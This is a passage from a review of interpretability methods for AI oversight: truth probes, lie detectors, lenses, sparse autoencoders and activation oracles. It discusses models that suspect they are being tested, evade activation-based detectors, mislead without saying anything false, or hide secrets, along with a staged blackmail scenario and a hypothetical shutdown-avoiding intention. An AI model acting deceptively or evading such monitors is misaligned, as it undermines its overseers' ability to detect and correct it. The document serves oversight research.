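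*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a clearer positive result from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello. Their probes could decode from the network's activations which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers changed an activation to indicate a white piece on e4 instead of a black one, the network's moves suited a board with a white piece there. The activations therefore carried information about the board, the network used that information, and the researchers could make it false.

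Ablation and steering can both mislead. An ablation may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Steering may change behaviour without altering a representation of anything. Chalmers points to a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters, which researchers labelled "sycophancy". A model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the direction may correspond to a habit rather than to the concept.

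Harding's criteria also apply to only one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. This matters for oversight because a model might use an activation as a sign that it is being tested when it does the researchers' task, but not when it does another task.

### Looking for truth without labels

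An overseer would most like to know what a model believes when people don't know the answer, but in those cases nobody can supply labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model believes without using labels. They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features of a model would share this logical structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that has it.

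For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers wrote one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the final word. A linear probe then gave each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimised the average over all questions of

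$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one is near 0, and it rules out a probe that always returns 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In the tests, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

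Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held the right answers even when the model gave wrong ones.

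Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $f$ of the questions, such as whether the question contains a certain word, and let it equal 1 or 0. Now consider a probe that returns $p^+=f$ and $p^-=1-f$. Its loss is

$$\big[f-(1-(1-f))\big]^2+\min\{f,\,1-f\}^2=0+0$$

so it is perfect by this measure, whatever the feature is. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such feature, or that training would find it. The researchers therefore ran experiments to see what the method finds in practice.

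Researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that comparing the two texts in a pair can fail to cancel out a feature they share, such as the added word, because that feature can create other differences between the texts, which the probe then picks up.

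A character's opinion was a more realistic distraction. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's view rather than the film review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them gave Alice's answer for texts about companies. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the film-review experiment may not have tracked Alice's opinion, because a feature for whether two words in the prompt match would give the same result.

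They expect later methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own, so more consistency rules may not exclude them. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because they record what people think is true, and there is no established procedure for labelling what a model knows.

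### Standards for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested contrast-consistent search and probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Adding negated sentences reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that the failures had a conceptual cause. On any collection of settled facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Labels on such a collection can't separate these properties, and each property is also consistent enough to satisfy contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels.

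In response, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four requirements that a state can meet to different degrees. Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence requires it to fit logically with the states for negations, combinations and rewordings. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, and use requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. The table applies these requirements and Harding's to the probes trained on plain city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B.

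| Requirement | Question about the city direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | Can a probe recover truth? | Yes, almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Use (Harding) | Does ablating it worsen true-or-false answers? | None in this study |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | Does correcting it repair wrong answers? | None in this study |
| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Is it right about familiar cities? | Yes, for plain sentences |
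| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Does it fit negations and "A and B"? | Reversed for negations in layers 4 to 10, good for both at layer 25 |
| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Does it work for other kinds of statement? | Poorly when the model has to count several cities |
| Use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Does it inform decisions that depend on the fact? | None in this study |

The difficulty of counting does not fully explain the uniformity result. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on that task scored 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on a similar task with two cities scored only 0.57 on it. The truth of the longer sentences was therefore decodable, but along a different direction from that of the shorter ones.

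Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's outputs, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the state. A test that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied to other models could partly answer this. Researchers ask the model whether Paris is in France, move the activation towards falsity, and check whether "True" becomes less likely. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a stronger test, in which a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and checks whether a model choosing what to carry in the rain picks a newspaper instead. Such a change would show the state affecting a practical choice as a belief does. This is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one say different things, even though both do better with true beliefs.

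### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved from asking whether models have a truth direction to asking where it is and how far it extends. *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed a classifier that handled negation and separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Its analysis relied on two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the relative importance of the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which the earlier study had examined, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction dominated. A result from one layer may therefore describe only a temporary stage of the computation.

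The best direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence made the best direction almost perpendicular to the one for the sentence alone. The harder sentences in the study were also longer. All four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile the conflicting results: general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones that work for only some subjects. Probes carried over well between most kinds of truth tested, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on lies told to please the user and on lies where the instructions reversed which answer was expected. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant moved the direction for lies told to please further from the others.

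*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation of why a model would compute truth at all. It analyses a one-layer model that reads texts containing two statements, which are either both correct or both random. If the first is wrong, the model should be less confident in what it has learned when it predicts the second, and a truth direction that adjusts this confidence emerges in training. This small model uses the direction to estimate how reliable a text is, which is narrower than believing or disbelieving a claim.

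### Propositions and attitudes

A truth direction at best marks a statement as true or false. Chalmers argues that overseers need to know both which proposition a system represents and what attitude it takes to it. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in an activation doesn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system could believe it, have it as a goal, assign it a probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, "this is a test" could be the model's own view, a possibility it is considering, or something it attributes to the user.

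Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing probes fall well short of this. Each standard probe covers one proposition that a researcher chose in advance, and training it requires knowing when that proposition is true. Feng and colleagues go further by decoding a name and a country separately, then checking whether the model has bound them together, which lets them recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". But these methods apply to belief-like states, and there is no obvious way to extend them to goals. Activations also show only attitudes that are active at the time, whereas a model's standing beliefs are in its weights.

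Claiming that a model has an intention requires evidence from more than one situation. Chalmers gives the rough principle that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a researcher thinks a model intends to avoid being shut down. If the model comes to believe that a different action would prevent the shutdown, it should switch to that action. If it keeps doing the same thing, it may only have a habit.

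We can say that an internal state represents something without deciding whether the model has a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, and Chalmers suggests using "belief" and "goal" in a similarly broad sense when predicting what an AI system will do.

### When a reliable indicator is enough

If an overseer can measure a probe's errors on cases like those it will be used on, the overseer doesn't need to know what the probe's direction represents. A probe that reliably gives a warning before a model misbehaves would be useful either way. The overseer can measure these errors for the professor's hint, where a second run supplies the right answer, and so learn how far to rely on the probe without settling what the model believes.

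The reply fails when the new cases differ in a way that breaks the correlation. The early-layer probes in Llama were almost perfect indicators of truth until a sentence contained "not", and their original scores did not reveal this weakness. Deliberate lying produces a similar failure. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation-based detectors were much less accurate on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. A probe for false statements can also work as intended and still miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false.

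Training can break the correlation too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's own method of reading activations, and recommends combining that method with other checks. Evidence that the model uses a signal probably helps here, because a model can more easily lose a signal that doesn't affect its behaviour than one that does. An overseer who wants to change the behaviour by editing the activation also needs this evidence, because editing a signal the model doesn't use would have no effect.

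An overseer may be unable to measure how reliably a probe detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can label which conversations are tests but not which ones the model suspected, so a probe trained on those labels may learn to recognise tests rather than the model's suspicion, and so flag tests that the model didn't notice.

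## How can internal states be displayed as words or labelled features?

A probe tests only for what a researcher chose in advance, so an overseer looking for something unexpected needs a method that lists what an activation contains. Some methods convert the activation into words from the target model's vocabulary. Others split it into components learned from many activations, and researchers label the components afterwards. Neither kind needs labelled examples or a second model trained to write explanations.

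### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the step that normally follows the last layer, rescaling (or normalisation) and multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and applies it to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Softmax turns the token scores, or logits, into probabilities, and researchers read the most probable tokens. Since each layer adds an update to the vector, these are the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *Steering off Course* (2025) credits the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and gives a version without the normalisation.

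The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give "been", "not" and "a", which could all come next but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The model may have identified the spider earlier, in a form that the logit lens can't read. For example, a model's activations might have just two entries. Its unembedding matrix scores "spider" by the first entry and "the" by the second. Its middle layers store the spider concept in the second entry, and its later layers move it to the first. Given the middle-layer activation (0, 3), and ignoring the normalisation, the logit lens scores "the" at 3 and "spider" at 0. The lens misses the concept because it reads the middle-layer activation as if it came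 from the last layer. This is probably why the logit lens often returns meaningless word fragments at early layers.

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2023 with the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a linear map and a constant vector so that the resulting list matched the model's final prediction. It therefore predicts the output well, but an overseer can already see the output. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens listed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and output predictions displaced "Mars" from the list. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

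In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda explains why fitting a map in this way causes the problem. A regression learns whatever tends to accompany an activation by the end of the computation, including results the model hasn't reached when the activation occurs, whereas an overseer wants to know what the activation contains at that point.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures the effect of changing an activation. Suppose a researcher slightly increases one entry of $h_{\ell,t}$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vectors at that position and the ones after it. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of a final vector changes per unit of change in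 each entry of the activation. The researchers averaged it over many texts and positions:

$$J_\ell=\underset{x,\;t,\;s\ge t}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $z_s$ is the final vector at position $s$, and the mean runs over texts $x$, positions $t$, and positions $s$ from $t$ onwards.

They used a thousand passages of 128 tokens, although ten passages were enough to beat both earlier lenses. The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers after it:

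$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the invented model, the later layers swap the two entries, so $J_\ell$ turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and "spider" ranks first. In Gemma 3 4B, the tutorial's Jacobian lens lists "Spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before it appears in the logit lens.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes that of the logit lens. The structure of the network shows what this leaves out. The final vector $z$ at a position is $h_\ell$ plus the updates $u_m$ from the later layers, so at that position

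$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_\ell}=I+\sum_{m\ge\ell}\frac{\partial u_m}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops the sum, which records how the later layers respond to the activation. Few updates remain near the end of the network, so the logit lens and the Jacobian lens give almost the same lists there. The logit lens also ignores effects on later positions, which matter because a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan" long before it writes the word. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens.

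The paper isn't fully consistent about the formula. The main text uses the final layer, but an appendix gives the penultimate layer as the default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise. The code outline also sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. For passages of 128 tokens, with every pair of positions weighted equally, summing them multiplies the matrix by 64.5. The normalisation removes any constant factor, so the list of words stays the same.

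Averaging over unrelated texts separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in a particular text. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call this the conceptual heart of the method. They compare it to the test of reportability in people, where researchers ask which mental contents a person could put into words, whether or not they do.

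Each token $w$ also has its own direction at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as $v_w=J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix with the fixed part of the normalisation absorbed into it. Apart from a factor shared by all tokens, the token's score is $\langle v_w,h_\ell\rangle$, so the direction works like a probe built without labels.

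Researchers can use the same directions to change an activation. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c=V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the coordinates:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the coordinates were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to both directions is unchanged.

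### How well the lenses recover known steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. It was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-step facts and word associations, but much better on the other four sets, which included poetry and foreign-language prompts. On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This result matters more than the rankings because a lens could list the right word without finding the direction the model uses.

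The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports the same weakness in two small GPT-2 models from 2019. The logit lens predicted the next token better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It also did better on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with the Jacobian lens's purpose. But the post doesn't test for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Nanda's team replicated the paper's core claims on a much larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

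### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its activations, so combinations of the directions $v_w$ can usually produce any activation at all. To say that an activation is a combination of word directions therefore says nothing unless the number of words is limited. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few word directions can produce with nonnegative weights:

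$$\mathcal{J}_k=\Big\{\sum_w a_w v_w \;:\; a_w\ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ are nonzero}\Big\}$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. In one appendix, they define the set using linear spans, which would allow negative weights, but the accompanying text describes the nonnegative version given here. To split an activation, an algorithm searches for the nearest point in this set. That point is the J-space component, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

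The researchers measured the limit of 25 by adding word directions one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 directions. These directions together explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas, each spread over several words, so 25 active words represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at once across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. The spread of an idea over several words can mislead an overseer, because a listed word may be related to the concept the model represents rather than naming it. After the model read "shark", for example, the lens also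 listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", which were not in the prompt.

### What happens when researchers change the words

The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so it isn't surprising that they predict what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". To test whether other directions for the same concept would work as well, they built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

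Another experiment tested whether a model could report a concept that it wasn't about to say. Researchers told the model that they might have inserted a thought, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its internal state while it read the question. The model named the inserted concept in most trials, but did not say the word elsewhere in its reply.

The researchers also varied the test in which Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic while copying a sentence about a painting. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" was the top word in the lens at several layers. A concept almost never appeared in the lens if the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning a concept was nearly as effective as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. If a prompt mentions a test, the word "test" in the lens is therefore weak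 evidence that the model suspects it is being tested.

When a model held two concepts at once, they appeared at the same token positions about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a silent calculation rarely appeared together. When one was in the lens's top ten, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The calculation's answer also reached the top five less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. An overseer who reads only one position might see the concept and miss the calculation.

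The spider-to-ant swap showed that models use some of these silent steps, but it did not rule out that the direction for an intermediate concept already contains part of the answer, so that swapping France for China also swaps some of Paris for Beijing. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% of the network's depth earlier, which suggests that the model uses that concept before it has the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen.

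The J-space component also had more effect than the remainder when the researchers built probes for the intermediates in 90 two-step prompts, again without the lens. Swapping a probe's J-space component produced the matching new answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. So most of the remainder's effect seems to depend on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

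If several parts of a network share one representation, changing it should affect every task that uses it. Swapping France's representation for China's changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have poor directions for them.

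Some tasks use a fact without using its J-space representation. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". In another, they changed the lens's line-length counts from the forties to the sixties.

| Task | Original response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
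| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Give the length of the line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
| Continue the text with the same line width | Breaks at about the right point | Breaks at the same point |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. "Spanish" appeared in the lens even when the model was only continuing the text, so its presence didn't mean that the task depended on it. For line length, by contrast, no number appeared in the lens when the model was only placing line breaks.

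The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing the steps down probably reduces the need to hold them internally, and it also makes them easier for an overseer to see.

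### What a list of words leaves out

At least 90% of the variance lies outside the measured J-space. As *J-Space* points out, variance measures size, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the information is missing. The J-space component is small but has a large effect on reports and multi-step answers. However, the line-length experiment shows that the remainder can hold facts that the model uses but the lens doesn't list. The researchers also removed the J-space component from a probe for tense. A past-tense sentence strongly activated the resulting probe, even though the word "past" was far down the lens's list.

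The reverse also happened when the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript was Python. The word "python" ranked much higher in the lens, but the reading from a probe for the actual programming language, again without its J-space component, barely changed. Other parts of the activation still represented the code as JavaScript, so an overseer who read only the lens's word list could conclude that the model believed the code was Python.

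Even a correct list may include a result without explaining how the model reached it. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens listed 21, but swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the model's answer, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space. For the next step, the lens listed "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes. They cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with its actual method.

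The restriction to single tokens is another limit, since the lens shows "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. They averaged the activations just before each word $w$ would naturally appear, giving $\mu_w$, and compared this with the average $\mu$ for all the words:

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. This lens recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes listed the answer too early. Neither version shows how words fit together, such as whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or to three.

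A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the corresponding concept. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer involves the J-space. Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends using it mainly to generate hypotheses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can look for components that have no one-word name. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a large set of learned directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In its basic form,

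$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first step, with weights $W_e$ and constants $b_e$, computes how active each feature is, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with 0. The second step adds the active features' directions, the columns of $W_d$, to produce the rebuilt activation $\hat h$. Training minimises $L$, which penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity. Researchers keep the directions at a fixed length because otherwise the network could reduce the activity penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

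Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.2 and a total activity of 3 has a loss of 0.5. A more accurate one with an error of 0.05 and a total activity of 6 has a loss of 0.65, so training favors the first. Many newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead.

The features cover much that a word list misses. Gurnee and colleagues compared a million of them with the Jacobian lens's directions at a middle layer. They excluded features that mainly trigger the next token and found that, at any layer, at most about 15% of the remaining features aligned closely with a few word directions. Many of the others tracked details of the text, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

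Unlike a word direction, a feature starts without a name. Researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. To score the resulting label, they give it to another model along with new passages. In one method, that model predicts how active the feature will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In another, it predicts which passages activate the feature. If 50 of 100 passages activate it and the model classifies 85 of the 100 correctly, the label scores 0.85.

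Such a score measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the target model uses the feature, or that training produced anything corresponding to it. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features received label scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a feature can respond to a group of similar texts and have a label that scores well. The random network shows how high a score can be when there is no learned computation to find, a role much like that of the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

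Other researchers tested whether the features were more useful than simpler methods. Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used them to build probes for 113 datasets, including when examples were scarce or mislabelled. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published the same year, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models. Taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it, and prompting the model was the best way to steer it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

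Despite these comparisons, the features could still be real but unhelpful for such tasks. In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether the features are real. On artificial data with known components, sparse autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the components. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well with mostly wrong features. On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values.

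| Test | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Version with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing outputs by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the components the target model uses. The results don't mean that arbitrary features work equally well, because the constrained versions still learned their other parts from the data.

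Suppressing a feature can show that it affects the model's behaviour, even if the feature's label is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that was most active on technical passages about neutron capture, a graph-algorithms conference and the Hubble constant. A label based on those passages might be "technical exposition". But the Jacobian lens matched the feature's direction to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature was also active on April Fools' science papers and the staged blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed it in that scenario, the model stated that the situation was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

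## Can a model be trained to answer questions about activations?

An overseer who reads word lists or labelled features still has to work out what they mean together. A probe gives a direct answer, but each new question needs new labelled examples. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations and an ordinary question as input and to answer in words. If the training generalises, the oracle can also answer questions it was not trained on.

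In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, similar to how developers teach models to answer questions about images. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training data and tested the resulting models on tasks very different from those in the training data.

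### How an oracle takes in an activation

The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. A researcher runs the target model on a text and records $K$ activations, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, from one layer. The researcher then writes the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question. For three activations from a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

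Early in the oracle's own computation, after its second layer, a program adds each activation to the oracle's vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. The formula scales the activation to the length of the vector it joins, without changing its direction. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the program adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) gives the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its size. This lets it accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment. Pan and colleagues had replaced the oracle's vectors instead of adding to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the vectors grew 100,000-fold during training.

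The oracle's remaining layers process the prompt as usual, and the oracle generates an answer one token at a time. It never receives the text that the target model was given.

### The training questions

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Kind of example | Number | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A model that has read the system prompt |
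| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens come before or after this? | The text itself |

For the system-prompt questions, the target model is given instructions, such as to act like a pirate. Some of the activations come only from the conversation after these instructions, so the oracle has to detect the instructions' effect there. The nearby-text questions need no human labels, and researchers can make more of these questions from any collection of text. The researchers compared training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

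### Finding a secret word

In an earlier project, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT to play the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted these models with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and the models replied without revealing the word. The researchers recorded the activations over the prompt and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

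The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals, which used the logit lens. The word isn't in the prompt, so the oracle could not have found it just by recovering the prompt. The oracle was also trained only on activations from the original Gemma, not from these fine-tuned models. It did noticeably better with a single activation, taken from the token that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers could discover this because they knew the secret words, but an overseer who didn't know the answer couldn't find the best position this way.

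This was one of four auditing tasks, in all of which researchers had given a model something to hide.

| What the oracle had to find | Result |
|---|---|
| The secret word | 21%, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals |
| The user's gender, which the model assumes but denies knowing | Better than the best earlier method of reading internals |
| An instruction written in code, which the model follows but won't reveal | 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method of reading internals |
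| The subject on which training had taught the model to give bad advice | About 2 out of 5, level with the earlier method |

A method that did not use the model's internals did even better on the coded instruction. Researchers began a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the target model complete it.

In the bad-advice task, the researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An auditing agent then used the oracle's descriptions to guess the subject of the fine-tuning. A score of 2 meant the agent had found the subject, such as risky financial advice. Higher scores required evidence of wider misbehaviour, which only one of the six models showed to a significant degree.

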